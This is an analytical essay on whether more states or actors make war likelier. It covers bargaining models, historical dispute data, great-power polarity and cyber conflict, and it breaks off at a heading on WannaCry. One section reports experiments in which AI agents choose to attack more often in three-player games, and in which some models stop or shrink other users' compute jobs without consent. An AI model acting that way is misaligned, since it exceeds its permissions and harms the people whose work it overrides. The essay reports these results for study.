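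The other reason is that one side may later have an incentive to break the deal. Suppose A will be strong enough next year to win 90 percent of the time. A could then demand nearly everything, because B would expect to lose money by fighting. A can promise now to keep an even split, but nobody can enforce that promise, so B may prefer to fight this year for an expected $30. Fearon also considers prizes that can't be divided, such as a throne, but thinks states can usually compensate each other with money or concessions on other issues.

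### Dividing a prize among three

Adding parties at first increases the gains from agreement. If three equally strong states are dividing $100 and a war of all against all would cost each of them $20, each expects about $13 from fighting. Their minimum demands add up to $40, which leaves $60 to share. With two states, $40 would be left. *More dangerous than dyads* (Gallop 2016) likewise finds that three states dividing a good always have a split they all prefer to war, as long as each fights for itself.

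Agreement gets harder when two of the states can combine against the third. Suppose any pair can take the whole $100 at no cost. A and B could shut out C and take $50 each. C could then offer B $60 to change sides and keep $40, after which A, left with nothing, could offer C $50. This can continue indefinitely because every split leaves some pair with less than $100 between them, and both members of that pair could gain by taking the whole amount. For every pair to have at least $100, the three pairs' totals would have to add up to at least $300, but they always add up to $200 because each state's share is counted twice.

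Losses from fighting can restore stability here too. If A and B would lose more than a third of the prize by attacking C, they do better to keep the two-thirds that an even split already gives them. With five equal states, where any three can overpower the other two, the attackers' losses have to exceed 40 percent of the prize. With nine, where any five can overpower the other four, the threshold is 44 percent, and it approaches half as the number of states grows. Attackers would easily lose that much in a nuclear war but might not in a disarming strike or a quiet act of sabotage, so coalitions seem most dangerous where they can attack and lose little.

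### A third state that rules out every compromise

Many disputes are about a policy that applies to everyone, such as how strictly to limit a weapon. Gallop places such policies on a line from 0, a complete ban, to 1, no limit at all. State 1 wants 0 and state 3 wants 1, and each state's loss is the distance between the policy and the one it wants. The winner of a war sets the policy. The two states are equally strong, so each expects to lose 0.5 on average from the policy set by a war. Fighting would add a loss of 0.125 for state 1 and 0.1 for state 3. State 1 therefore accepts any policy up to 0.625 and state 3 accepts any policy from 0.4 up, so they can settle anywhere between 0.4 and 0.625.

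Adding an equally strong state 2 that wants 0.5 gives state 1 a more moderate opponent to attack. The policy after that war will be either 0 or 0.5. State 1 then loses only 0.375 on average, including its losses from the war itself, so it rejects any policy above 0.375. State 3 can also attack state 2 instead, so it rejects any policy below 0.65. No policy satisfies both state 1 and state 3, even though state 2 has threatened neither of them.

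A bystander's willingness to join the war can reverse this. If state 3 would enter a war between the other two, state 1 risks ending up with a policy of 1, so attacking the moderate state is no longer attractive. The table applies Gallop's formulas to two of the paper's examples.

| Situation | State 1 accepts up to | State 3 accepts from | Is there a deal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| States 1 and 3 alone | 0.625 | 0.40 | Yes |
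| Moderate state added, bystanders stay out | 0.375 | 0.65 | No |
| Moderate state added, bystanders join if it pays | 0.625 | 0.40 | Yes |
| Moderate state wants 0.1 and is three times as strong | 0.36 | 0.40 | No |

In the last row, war would reduce the payoffs of states 1 and 3 by 0.1 each, and without the other state they could have settled anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6. With the other state present, they fight, even though all three have full information and would keep every promise. Gallop thinks the threat of American intervention keeps the peace between China and Taiwan, as in the third row. By contrast, Syria's willingness to fight did not deter Israel from invading Lebanon in 1982.

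Gallop simulated 6,888,000 combinations of strength, cost and preference, and 75,051 of them (1.1 percent) ended in war. War was more common when preferences were further apart. The two-state version of the model would produce no wars. Nobody knows how common each combination is in practice, so the 1.1 percent isn't a probability of war. The model also lets the winner of a two-sided war set the policy for the bystander, who has one chance to join and can't resist later. Real states can object after the war, which should make attacking a moderate neighbor less tempting than it is in the model.

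Gallop also reports that about 2 percent of militarized disputes between two states have become wars, compared with 15 percent of disputes among three or more. For disputes among exactly three, the figure is about 10 percent. This fits the theory, but serious disputes also draw in more countries, so the extra participants may be as much a result of the danger as a cause of it.

Private information can also spread conflict from one pair of parties to another. *Rationalist Explanations for Two-Front War* models a central state with an enemy on each side. Uncertainty about one enemy can lead to war with both, because the result on one front changes the balance of power on the other. The second enemy may join the war early, before the central state can win and turn on it, or the central state may attack one enemy to be stronger against the other.

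### Keeping many promises

Once the parties have a deal, they have to check that everyone keeps it. If nine states each inspect the other eight, they need 72 sets of inspections. A shared inspectorate would need only nine, but all nine states would have to trust it.

Somebody also has to act against cheats, and each party would rather leave that to the others. The same problem arises with threats to sabotage a rival's AI project. Gallop notes that even allies in a war may hold back and let a partner do most of the fighting. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses a game in which this temptation grows with the number of players. Each player can keep one unit or put it into a common pool, which is doubled and shared equally among all players. If everyone contributes, each gets 2, and if nobody does, each keeps 1. But in a group of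 n players, a player gets back only 2/n of its own contribution, which is 0.5 in a group of four and 0.03 in a group of 64.

Repeated dealings make cheating less attractive. Suppose all the players in a group of n stop contributing for good after any breach. A player then does best to keep contributing if it values the next round at least (n − 2)/(2n − 2) as much as the current one. This threshold is 33 percent for a group of four and 49 percent for 64. It never exceeds half, so sufficiently patient players can cooperate in groups of any size.

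Mistakes are a bigger problem in larger groups. If each player has a 1 percent chance per round of failing to contribute by accident, the chance that cooperation collapses in a given round is 4 percent in a group of four and 47 percent in a group of 64. Milder punishment aimed only at the player who failed to contribute would avoid this, but then someone has to identify that player and accept a loss to punish them.

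Extra parties can also help. If B fears that A will grow stronger and break their deal, a third state can promise to fight beside B, which may make A's promise believable. Among nine states, any two have seven possible guarantors. A mediator can also carry information that the rivals wouldn't believe from each other. But mediation can't help where no acceptable policy exists, and Gallop's model already assumes something like an ideal mediator, who proposes a peaceful policy whenever there is one. A guarantor may also have its own preferences about the outcome, which makes it one more party to satisfy.

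### Experiments with AI agents

In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, Chupilkin (2026) directly tested the effect of adding a third player. In each period, two or three copies of a language model chose at the same time whether to attack or do nothing. A player did best by attacking while the others held back, and worst by holding back while someone else attacked. Peace was better than everyone attacking. The first attack ended the game. Four models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each played 20 games with two players and 20 with three.

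War broke out in 65 percent of the two-player games and 81 percent of the three-player games, and the rate rose for all four models. The increase wasn't only due to having one more potential attacker, because individual agents also attacked more often: 79 of 160 (49 percent) did so in the two-player games, compared with 149 of 240 (62 percent) in the three-player games. Anthropic's model never attacked in the two-player games, but 30 percent of its three-player games ended in war. The first attack ended the game, so the third player couldn't punish the attacker. In a truel, or three-way duel, the threat of such punishment keeps three perfect marksmen from shooting.

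Letting the agents exchange public messages reduced the rate of war from 65 to 42.5 percent, but Chupilkin tested this only with two players, so we don't know whether it helps as much with three.

A game like this can isolate the effect of adding one player, which historical comparisons can't do because real crises differ in so many ways at once. But the results don't show how often governments would fight, because the agents had no territory, citizens or allies to lose, and the models had presumably been trained on some of the theories that predict more war among three parties. One agent justified its attack as the "maximin, risk-dominant choice", a phrase that could have come from a textbook. The results are better evidence of how AI agents might behave if governments relied on them in a crisis, although these models are no longer new.

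Willis and colleagues studied much larger groups. They had three small models write strategies for the pool game and two other games, with instructions to be either selfish or public-spirited. Then 512 simulated users played in groups of four or 64 and tended to copy whoever did better. The table shows the total payoff after 2,000 rounds of copying, where 0 percent is the worst possible and 100 percent the best.

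| Game | Groups of 4 | Groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Contributing to a common pool | 65% | 4% |
| Averting a disaster if at least half contribute | 57% | 23% |
| Harvesting a resource that can run out | 91% | 15% |

A group of four sometimes consists entirely of cooperators, who then do so well that others copy them, but this almost never happens in a group of 64. The players couldn't communicate or see who had cheated, so the experiment leaves out most of what treaties are meant to provide. A shared norm may also have less influence in a larger group. *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (2026) cites experiments in which AI agents followed a majority less strongly as the group grew.

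Agents that serve different people coordinate badly even when they can talk to each other. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested groups of 4, 8 or 16 researchers who shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. A single agent serving everyone achieved 64 percent of the best possible result with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and 32 percent with the smaller Sonnet 5. When each researcher had a separate agent, the results fell to 30 and 12 percent, or 7 and 2 percent without messages between the agents.

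Many agents in the larger teams never did anything. With Sonnet 5, the share that acted fell from 66 percent in teams of four to 10 percent in teams of sixteen, so the larger teams had fewer active agents in total. Jobs and budgets also differed between team sizes, which may explain part of the drop. Such inaction would be bad for enforcing a treaty, but it might be harmless or even welcome in a crisis where the danger is an attack.

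OpenAI's and Alibaba's models stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 never did. In another task, groups ordered food or booked trips together, and one user made a special request. The agent that placed the order had almost always been sent the request, but when it acted, it had the request in view only 47 to 67 percent of the time. Forcing agents to read their messages before acting fixed 73 percent of the failed Opus 5 runs, while simply rerunning them fixed 46 percent. A reassuring message between governments could fail in the same way if a fast automated system acts before reading it.

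Agreement can get harder with more parties even when they share a goal. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared one agent with a team of nine on building a program to decide which patients to treat for sepsis. All the agents in each comparison ran the same Anthropic model. The program could not both catch nearly all the cases and stay within budget. With Mythos Preview, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for the single agent's. The gap was about 1 point with Sonnet 4.6, and on a different task Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of any model.

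In the sepsis task, agents in teams were less likely to test the whole program, notice the harm and try to fix it. These three behaviors statistically accounted for 84 percent of the gap between one agent and nine. Putting one agent in charge of safety and giving everyone a written safety specification reliably helped, but having agents review one another's work did not. The experiment did not vary the number of programmers, and each programmer had a separate part of the program, so the division of labor may matter as much as the number of agents.

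Sovereign states can't easily put one state in charge, but a rule agreed in advance may serve the same purpose. In another of Paliskara and colleagues' tasks, four agents had to get software fixes approved before a deadline that not all of them could meet. On their own, Opus 5 agents achieved 81 percent of the best possible result. With a leader and a known order of priority they reached 97 percent, and they did about as well with the order alone. A release manager set that order, whereas states would have to negotiate theirs, and each would want to be near the top.

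## Did wars become more frequent as the number of states grew?

Between 1870 and 2001, the number of sovereign states rose from 47 to 187. If extra parties make conflict more likely, conflict should have become more frequent over this period. Harrison and Wolf (2011), in *The Frequency of Wars*, found that the number of pairs of countries that clashed each year rose by about 2 percent a year.

University of Warwick's *Wars steadily increase for over a century* reports that the average number of pairs of countries in conflict rose from 6 a year between 1870 and 1913 to 17 in the period of the two world wars, 31 during the Cold War and 36 in the 1990s. The counts come from a dataset called Militarized Interstate Disputes, which grades each dispute from 1 (no military action) to 5 (war). They include everything from level 3 upward, so sending warships or closing a border was enough. Because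 the counts are of pairs, a clash between one country and an alliance of three added three to the total. Leaving out every conflict that involved the United States hardly changed the trend.

| | 1870–1913 | 1990s | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in dispute each year | 6 | 36 | 6 times as many |
| States (in 1870 and 2001) | 47 | 187 | 4 times as many |
| Dyads | 1,081 | 17,391 | 16 times as many |
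| Disputes per 100 states | 13 | 19 | Up 51% |
| Disputes per 1,000 dyads | 5.6 | 2.1 | Down 63% |

Disputes grew faster than the number of states but much more slowly than the number of pairs of states, so the rate per pair fell by roughly 60 percent. If disputes grow in proportion to some power of the number of states, that power is about 1.3 based on these figures. This is closer to 1, which would mean a fixed risk per state, than to 2, which would mean a fixed risk per pair. This is a rough estimate from two endpoints, and it doesn't show what effect adding a state would have.

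Disputes and countries did not increase in step over the years in between. Disputes nearly tripled between the first period and the second, but Harrison and Wolf's count of countries changed little until about 1950. The number of countries then rose sharply, while disputes only about doubled. So something other than the number of states caused much of the early rise in disputes, and the two world wars are an obvious candidate.

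### Are disputes wars?

Gleditsch and Pickering (2014), in *Wars are becoming less frequent*, objected that most of these disputes were nothing like wars. Researchers usually call a conflict a war only if it causes at least 1,000 battle deaths. By that standard, there have very rarely been more than three wars between states under way in the same year, and there were none from 2004 to 2010. Of the 1,553 disputes in the dataset that involved the use of force, only 313 had any recorded deaths. In one dispute without recorded deaths, which lasted three days in 1997, Canada seized four American fishing boats and their captains paid a fine.

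They also suspected that the trend came partly from gaps in the early data. Before 1920, the dataset generally recognized a country as a state only if it had diplomatic relations with Britain and France. This rule left out China and much of Latin America for long periods. Minor incidents from recent decades are also easier to find because there are more news sources to search.

In a reply about their original article, Harrison and Wolf (2012) accepted that "war" was the wrong word for the disputes they had counted, because only 107 reached that level. But they denied that the rest were trivial. The German occupation of Czechoslovakia and the Soviet occupation of the Baltic states both appear in the dataset as uses of force without recorded deaths. Harrison and Wolf also searched the descriptions of 164 uses of force between 1992 and 2001. Of these, 49 mentioned fish or boats, while 109 contained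 words such as "troop", "attack" or "kill". The upward trend in wars and uses of force remained when they excluded the years before 1914.

Their answer about missing incidents is weaker. They point out that minor disputes make up a larger share of the records in the late nineteenth century than later, which seems odd if many minor disputes are missing from the earlier records. But the true share may have been even larger, and serious clashes could also be missing where sources are poor. The safest reading is that recorded disputes increased but wars did not.

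Gleditsch and Pickering also tested whether the number of states predicts how many wars are under way in a given year. When they assumed a straight-line trend over time, the number of states had almost no effect. When they allowed the trend to curve, each additional state was associated with 0.038 more wars, or about one more for every 26 states. The number of states grew over time, so it is hard to separate its effect from the trend over time.

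In their reply, Harrison and Wolf estimate how likely one more state would be to enter a dispute. In the decade to 2001, the world had 187 countries on average, of which 92 were not democracies, and 38 pairs had a dispute each year. If democracies never fight each other, each of the remaining pairs had about a 0.3 percent chance of a dispute in a given year. A new country that isn't a democracy could fight any of the 187 existing countries, so its chance of at least one dispute in a year is 1 − 0.997^187, or 43 percent. A new democracy could fight only the 92 non-democracies, so its chance is 24 percent.

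The example treats a new state as equally likely to clash with a neighbor and with a country on the other side of the world. It also applies the average rate per pair to the new pairs, although that rate fell as the number of pairs grew. The example implies that one more state adds about 0.42 disputes a year on average. If disputes instead kept growing with the 1.3 power of the number of states, one more state would add about 0.26.

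### Most pairs have little to fight about

*Dangerous Dyads* (Bremer 1992) compared all pairs of states from 1816 to 1965 to find out which ones go to war. The conditions associated with war were, in declining order of importance, a shared border or something close to it, no alliance, no advanced economy, no democracy, no overwhelming superiority on one side, and the presence of a major power.

Countries that are close together are much more likely to come into conflict. Harrison and Wolf cite research in which two countries less than 1,000 kilometers apart had a 4.5 percent chance of conflict in 2000, up from 3.7 percent in 1970. The average for all pairs in the 1990s was about 0.2 percent.

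The number of neighboring pairs can't grow nearly as fast as the total number of pairs. If every state is a single piece of territory, n states can form at most 3n − 6 pairs with a common border. That maximum is 135 for 47 states and 555 for 187, about a fourfold increase, while the total number of pairs grows about sixteenfold.

Many researchers therefore study only what they call relevant dyads. *The Relevance of Politically Relevant Dyads* (Lemke and Reed, 2001) defines these as pairs of neighbors and pairs that include at least one major power. If there were five major powers in both 1870 and 2001, the number of pairs with at least one major power would have increased from 220 to 920. Adding the largest possible number of neighboring pairs gives 355 relevant dyads in 1870 and 1,475 in 2001, about four times as many.

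Disputes rose sixfold, so the rate per relevant dyad rose by around 40 percent, while the rate per dyad of any kind fell by about 60 percent. The 40 percent figure is very approximate, partly because some neighboring pairs also include a major power and colonial empires were not single pieces of territory. Still, much of the apparent decline comes from adding pairs that were never likely to fight, so the direction of the trend depends on which pairs we count.

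Actors with missiles, pathogens or cyberweapons can reach targets far beyond their neighbors. If most pairs of countries have stayed peaceful because distant targets are hard to reach, such weapons could make many more pairs dangerous. Longer reach would matter less if distant countries have stayed peaceful because they have nothing to dispute.

### How often large wars happen

Clauset (2020) warns in *On the Frequency and Severity of Interstate Wars* that dividing the number of wars by the growing number of pairs of states will produce a downward trend even if wars worldwide are as frequent as before. With sixteen times as many pairs and the same number of wars, the rate per pair falls by 94 percent.

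Clauset studied the 95 wars between states that began from 1823 to 2003 and caused at least 1,000 battle deaths. A new one began every 1.91 years on average, and the gaps between them were statistically indistinguishable from what a constant yearly chance of war would produce. The number of states seems to have made no difference to how often wars began, though 95 wars are too few to rule out a modest effect. Gleditsch and Pickering's complaint about missing early states also applies to Clauset's list, which comes from the same research project. If the list leaves out nineteenth-century wars, wars may actually have become less frequent.

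The sizes of wars vary far more than their timing. The smallest wars on the list had 1,000 battle deaths, while the Second World War had 16.6 million. Above about 7,000 battle deaths, war sizes follow a power law, which means that very large wars are rare but much more common than they would be under a bell curve. Clauset estimates that wars with at least a million battle deaths are about 30 percent as common as wars with at least 100,000.

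This makes it hard to know whether the decades after 1945 were unusually peaceful. Clauset defined a large war as one with at least 26,625 battle deaths, which covers the deadliest quarter of wars. There were 19 of these from 1823 to 1939, or one every 6.2 years. From 1940 to 2003 there were only five, or one every 12.8 years. Many scholars call the later period the "long peace" and think the world had changed.

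Clauset tested whether the long postwar peace could be luck by keeping the dates of the 95 wars but assigning each a size at random from the historical record. About 62 percent of the simulated histories contained a stretch at least as peaceful as the real one. A stretch as violent as 1914 to 1939, with ten large wars in 27 years, appeared in 11 percent. Large wars would have to continue at the slower postwar rate until about 2103 to show that the long peace was more than luck.

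That reflects how little the data can prove. Clauset doesn't deny that alliances, trade or democracy may have reduced the risk, and suggests that opposing changes could have canceled out. For example, war became less common among European powers but more common in parts of Africa, the Middle East and Southeast Asia, where many of the new states were.

If nothing has changed, the chance of a war with at least as many battle deaths as the Second World War is about 43 percent per century. Extending the curve for past wars to 1.2 billion deaths, or 15 percent of the world's people, gives roughly one such war in 1,500 years. This shouldn't be taken as a forecast, because the curve describes battle deaths and none of the wars it is based on involved two sides using nuclear weapons on each other. A new weapon would also likely change the curve.

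### Eight conflicts in 2025

The calm that Gleditsch and Pickering described has since ended. Uppsala University's *UCDP* (2026) reports eight conflicts between states in 2025, up from two in 2023 and the most since its records began in 1946. The threshold for these figures is lower than for a war, since a conflict between states needs only 25 deaths in a year to count (Our World in Data, *Number of ongoing conflicts per state*, 2026).

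The Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) lists fighting between Russia and Ukraine, India and Pakistan, Afghanistan and Pakistan, and Thailand and Cambodia, as well as several conflicts involving Israel, Iran, Yemen and the United States. India and Pakistan both have nuclear weapons. Rustad (2026), in *Conflict Trends*, adds that the increase continued in 2026 with a war between the United States and Iran.

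The number of states did not change between 2023 and 2025, so it can't explain a fourfold rise in conflicts. The conflicts were also connected. Israel was a party to three of the eight. If eight conflicts were distributed at random among all pairs of states, the chance that some country would be in three or more of them would be about 1 percent. A formula that gives each pair its own independent chance of war doesn't account for conflicts spreading in this way.

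Deaths were even more concentrated than conflicts. The war between the large armies of Russia and Ukraine killed at least 94,700 people in 2025, about 62 percent of all battle-related deaths in the world. The rest died in 64 other conflicts involving states, most of them too small to count as wars. The Russia-Ukraine deaths in that one year were more than three times Clauset's threshold for a large war, though the Uppsala figures include civilians killed in the fighting.

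### Two great powers or several?

The number of great powers may matter more to the risk of catastrophe than the number of states, because most of the 140 states added since 1870 could never have fought a world war. Scholars have argued since the 1960s about whether a world with two great powers is safer than one with several.

Deutsch and Singer gave two reasons to prefer a world with several powers over one with two. With more powers, a country's opponent on one issue is more often its partner on another, which makes it harder for the world to split into two permanent camps. Each power also has to divide its attention. With five powers, each can give every other power only a quarter of its attention on average, instead of concentrating entirely on one rival.

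In Richardson's model of arms races, this would mean that k, the strength of the reaction to each rival, shrinks as rivals are added. If k is 0.4 with one rival and 0.1 with four, each power's total reaction is the same, so five powers would settle at the same level of arms as two. The weak point is the assumption that governments behave this way. A government that feels threatened from four directions may spend more in total instead of dividing the same effort among its rivals.

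Kenneth Waltz, who later welcomed the slow spread of nuclear weapons, thought two great powers were safer than several. The United States and the Soviet Union could each survive an attack and retaliate, and neither depended on its allies, so each could restrain its own. When Britain and France seized the Suez Canal in 1956, the United States made them back down. Waltz agreed that several powers would have to divide their attention, but he expected them to make more mistakes as a result.

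Wayman, in *Bipolarity and War*, argued that the two sides were partly talking about different things. Power can be concentrated in two states or spread among several, and in either case states can form two hostile blocs or have looser, more varied ties. Wayman gives European examples of all four combinations.

| | Looser ties | Two hostile blocs |
|---|---|---|
| Power spread among several states | After the First World War, before Hitler | Second World War |
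| Power concentrated in two states | Early 1970s | Early 1950s |

Wayman compared these two features with the record of war among major powers from 1816 to 1965. Wars were smaller when power was concentrated in two states, in both the nineteenth and twentieth centuries. War was more common when alliances formed two blocs, but only in the twentieth century. The two features were almost uncorrelated, so Wayman criticized earlier statistical tests, including those of Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, for failing to distinguish them.

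The outbreak of the First World War shows why spreading power among several states might make wars larger. Germany felt surrounded, and Austria-Hungary was its only European ally. Germany needed to keep that ally, so it promised support in the dispute with Serbia, and a local quarrel drew in most of Europe. A superpower that doesn't need its allies can refuse to support one that makes reckless demands.

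If this is right, Waltz has the better case about catastrophe. Deutsch and Singer's looser ties may prevent some wars, but a few enormous wars account for most of the deaths in Clauset's data, so a world with more frequent but smaller wars could easily be safer. The best combination in Wayman's scheme would be two dominant powers with many friendships between their blocs, as in the early 1970s, but nobody can choose the number of great powers and the pattern of alliances separately.

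### What the record can't separate

These conclusions about great powers rest on very few cases. By the usual dating, the world was multipolar until 1945 and bipolar until about 1990, so Wayman's 150 years of data include only one change from one system to the other and about 20 years of bipolarity. If several great powers fought a general war once every 50 years on average, they would still have about a 41 percent chance of going 45 years without one. The peace between the superpowers is therefore weak evidence that two great powers are safer than several. At that rate, the peace would have to last about 150 years before luck became an unlikely explanation.

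The bipolar period was also the first with nuclear weapons. If fear of retaliation kept the two sides from fighting each other directly, three or four great powers with the same weapons might have been just as restrained. The modern record has no long period with two great powers and no nuclear weapons for comparison.

Technology also changed for smaller states. Harrison and Wolf think conflicts became more frequent because governments could afford more of them. Destructive power became cheaper, governments learned to tax and borrow more, and trade with distant partners kept their economies going while they fought their neighbors. Gleditsch and Pickering reply that the balance between two rivals stays the same if weapons become cheaper for everyone. That reply works if all that matters is who would win, but it is weaker if cheap weapons also help an attacker strike before its victim can respond.

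A correlation between the number of states and the number of disputes doesn't show that more states caused more disputes, because wars can also create states. The First World War broke up the Austro-Hungarian and Ottoman empires, and the desire for independent states had helped to start it. Harrison and Wolf quote the sociologist Charles Tilly's remark that "war made the state and states made war". More recent states such as Kosovo also emerged from conflict.

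Some of the increase may come from how conflicts are classified. The dataset excluded fighting between Serbs and Croats while Yugoslavia existed, because it was internal, but could count the same fighting as a dispute between states once Croatia was independent. Counting only interstate conflict makes a country's breakup look more dangerous than it was, because the count omits the internal violence that came before.

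The colonial empires mostly broke up peacefully after 1945, but many of the new states inherited divided populations, fragile economies and borders that others had drawn. Those conditions may explain their disputes better than the number of states does. A company or government that acquires a powerful AI system doesn't inherit a disputed border, although it may well face a rival.

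## What does cyber conflict show about a world of many attackers?

Distance keeps most pairs of countries from fighting, but hackers can reach almost any country. Dozens of states, along with criminal gangs and some teenagers, can break into computers on the other side of the world. None of them is an independently capable actor in the strict sense, because no cyberattack has come close to the threshold for a catastrophe. Still, cyber conflict is the closest existing case of a world in which many actors can strike whenever they like.

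States that can attack any country online seem to have spread theft much further than sabotage. They still mostly sabotage countries they were already in dispute with. *2025 Cyber Activity Balance* (Rottinger, Bendiek and Hemmelskamp, 2026) reports that the North Korean group Lazarus, known mainly for stealing money and secrets, had targets in 31 countries. Russian groups active in the European Union were more interested in disruption and hit fewer than three countries each on average. Recorded Future's *Cyber on the Geopolitical Battlefield* likewise links most operations by smaller powers to regional conflicts, spying abroad or surveillance at home.

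### How many states can attack?

The number of states with cyber forces depends on the definition. Clapper, Lettre and Rogers (2017), in *Foreign Cyber Threats to the United States*, told the US Senate that more than 30 nations were developing offensive cyber capabilities in late 2016. Chatham House (2023) cites a 2022 study that found 37 states with cyber units or commands. Smeets (2022), in *Building a Cyber Force Is Even Harder Than You Thought*, counted over 40 states with a publicly established command and at least a dozen more planning one. A broader definition, which includes any active-duty military organization that directs cyber operations, gives seven states in 2000, ten in 2007 and 61 in 2018, or just over a third of the countries with armed forces by then.

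Far fewer states are known to have carried out cyberattacks. The public tracker that the Council on Foreign Relations launched in 2017 initially listed 16 countries suspected of operations since 2005 (*CFR Tracker Documents Rise in States Sponsoring Cyberattacks*). Recorded Future, a security company, found groups operating from 13 countries in 2025 in addition to China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, for a total of at least 17. The two lists used different methods, and neither can include undetected operations, but they don't suggest that the number of attackers has grown nearly as fast as the number of cyber commands.

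Smeets's explanation is that a cyber command is much easier to announce than to run. Besides programmers, it needs linguists, lawyers, analysts who understand the target country, strategists who can say what an attack is supposed to achieve, and a realistic place to test its tools. Stuxnet, the American and Israeli sabotage of Iran's nuclear centrifuges, also relied on a Dutch agent posing as a mechanic. According to Nakayama's (2023) review of Smeets's book, *No shortcuts*, the book concludes that only a few states actively carry out cyber operations. Another reviewer, in Lawfare, thought this too dismissive because at least a dozen countries have competent forces that they use mostly for intelligence. Both could be right, since a force that is good at spying may never have attempted sabotage.

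The number of programs is therefore a poor substitute for the number of capable actors in formulas that multiply a risk by n. Setting n to 61 for 2018 would have given a newly opened office the same weight as Russian military intelligence.

Non-state attackers are harder to count. CERT-EU's *Threat Landscape Report 2025* identifies at least 174 threat actors that targeted EU institutions or the organizations around them in 2025, up from 110 in 2024. Better detection may explain some of the increase. Even as the number of identified actors rose, recorded operations against targets anywhere in the EU fell from 211 to 179.

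### How often do attacks happen, and how bad are they?

Modern War Institute's *Tracking Competition in Cyberspace* describes the Dyadic Cyber Incident Dataset, which records 433 cyber incidents between rival states from 2000 to 2020, or about 21 a year. Of these, 61 percent were espionage and 28 percent were simple disruption. Only 10.7 percent, about two a year, did more serious damage to the target's systems. On a severity scale of 1 to 10, where 10 means mass death, no incident scored above 6. The target government made a concession in 2.8 percent of cases.

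The European Repository of Cyber Incidents (EuRepoC), led by Heidelberg University, covers a wider range of incidents, including many attacks by criminals. EuRepoC's *Global Dataset of Cyber Incidents* has 3,416 incidents that began between 2000 and 2024. Rottinger and colleagues counted 659 operations worldwide in 2025, down from 794 the year before. Only 11 of the 179 operations against EU targets reached an intensity of 5 or 6, the highest levels recorded.

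The most alarming incidents of 2025 involved physical equipment. In April, hackers linked to Russia took control of a dam in Norway and released water for several hours before anyone noticed, though nobody was hurt. In December, a simultaneous attack on many small Polish energy sites failed.

As with catalytic war, a record without catastrophes sets only a loose limit on the risk. If every incident had the same independent chance of becoming a catastrophe, 3,416 incidents without one would rule out, at 95 percent confidence, only a chance above about 1 in 1,140. With 659 operations a year, a chance that high would produce a catastrophe in 44 percent of years. Counting by year gives a tighter limit, because 25 years without a catastrophe rule out a yearly risk above about 11 percent. The true risk is presumably far lower than either limit, but we infer this mainly from the fact that most of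 these incidents were data thefts that could never have killed large numbers of people, rather than from the length of the record.

### Do cyberattacks lead to war?

Governments have almost never answered a cyberattack with armed force. GCSP (2025), a policy brief from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, cites the SolarWinds attack, in which Russian intelligence got into American government networks through a software company. The United States suffered serious strategic losses but did not respond militarily. After Iran attacked Albanian government systems in 2022, Albania considered invoking NATO's mutual-defense clause but expelled Iran's diplomats instead.

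The clearest exception is probably Israel's May 2019 bombing of a building in Gaza that it said housed Hamas hackers. Israel and Hamas were already exchanging rockets and air strikes that weekend, so the hacking didn't start the fighting.

More often, cyberattacks accompany a war that began for other reasons. SIPRI's *Cyber and digital technologies* reports that in May 2025 India and Pakistan openly combined cyber operations with armed conflict for the first time, and that Iran and Israel attacked each other's networks during their confrontation that year.

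Even a war may not immediately cause a surge in cyberattacks. The United States began military operations against Iran on February 28, 2026, but EuRepoC's *Cyber Conflict Briefing* found no measurable increase in operations against American targets in the first quarter. The second-quarter briefing (Zettl-Schabath, Rottinger and colleagues, 2026) reported more attacks on American critical infrastructure. For the first time, Iran was the country most often identified as an attacker, with 13 of the quarter's 162 recorded operations.

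So the independent-chances formula may fit cyberattacks fairly well but be of little use for understanding wars. Hundreds of attacks a year can occur without setting off a larger conflict, at least while each does limited damage.

### Restraint or difficulty?

The limited damage has two main explanations, with very different implications for a world with more attackers. Attackers may be able to do much worse but choose not to, or decisive attacks may be very hard to carry out.

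The World Economic Forum's *Why we need to measure military cyber power* (2018) describes a similar divide. Some strategists believed that whoever attacked first could cripple an enemy's networks. Many scholars replied that no cyberattack had directly killed anyone and that most of the damage was reversible. The claim about deaths is now somewhat weaker, because in 2025 a London hospital trust confirmed that a ransomware attack on its blood-testing provider had contributed to a patient's death.

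The political scientist Thomas Rid made the best-known case for skepticism about cyberwar in *Cyber War Will Not Take Place* (2012). Rid took from Carl von Clausewitz the idea that an act of war is violent, is a means to an end, and serves a political purpose. He argued that no cyberattack had met all three conditions, and that what people called cyberwar was sabotage, espionage or subversion, which are much older than computers. His argument is partly about the definition of war, and an attack could do enormous harm without meeting that definition.

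Lennart Maschmeyer gave a more practical reason in *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021). A cyberattack uses the victim's systems against it, so the attacker depends on machines that somebody else designed and may change. The attacker wants to act quickly, do a lot of damage and control the effects, but improving one of these tends to worsen the others. Moving fast leaves less time to study the target. A more damaging attack is more likely to be discovered early or to have effects the attacker can't control.

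Russia's operations in Ukraine fit this pattern. In December 2015, after long preparation, hackers cut off power to about 225,000 customers for up to six hours. A more sophisticated attack a year later blacked out part of Kyiv for about an hour. After the full-scale invasion of 2022, when Russia had little reason to hold back, it did most of its damage to the Ukrainian grid with missiles and drones.

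That is good evidence for difficulty, but restraint may still matter between powers at peace. According to CERT-EU, spying and "prepositioning" (getting into a system to be ready to attack it later) accounted for 38 percent of the activity it recorded in 2025. Access saved for a war leaves no damage to measure, so we can't infer from the absence of severe attacks how severe they would be if an attacker used everything it had.

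Attackers who can't do more damage have an obvious reason to claim that they chose not to. In June 2026, Handala, a group that EuRepoC links to the Iranian government, broke into a Californian water company and published customer data. It said it could have interrupted the water supply but had decided not to for now. Security experts found no evidence that the group had reached the systems that control the water, although it had destroyed data on other victims' networks before.

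If cyberattacks do little damage mainly because they are difficult, better tools will make them more damaging even if nobody's intentions change. If the main reason is attackers' restraint, the danger comes from new attackers who have less to lose. AI could bring both changes at once by making attacks easier for established powers and possible for people who couldn't carry them out before.

### WannaCry and NotPetya

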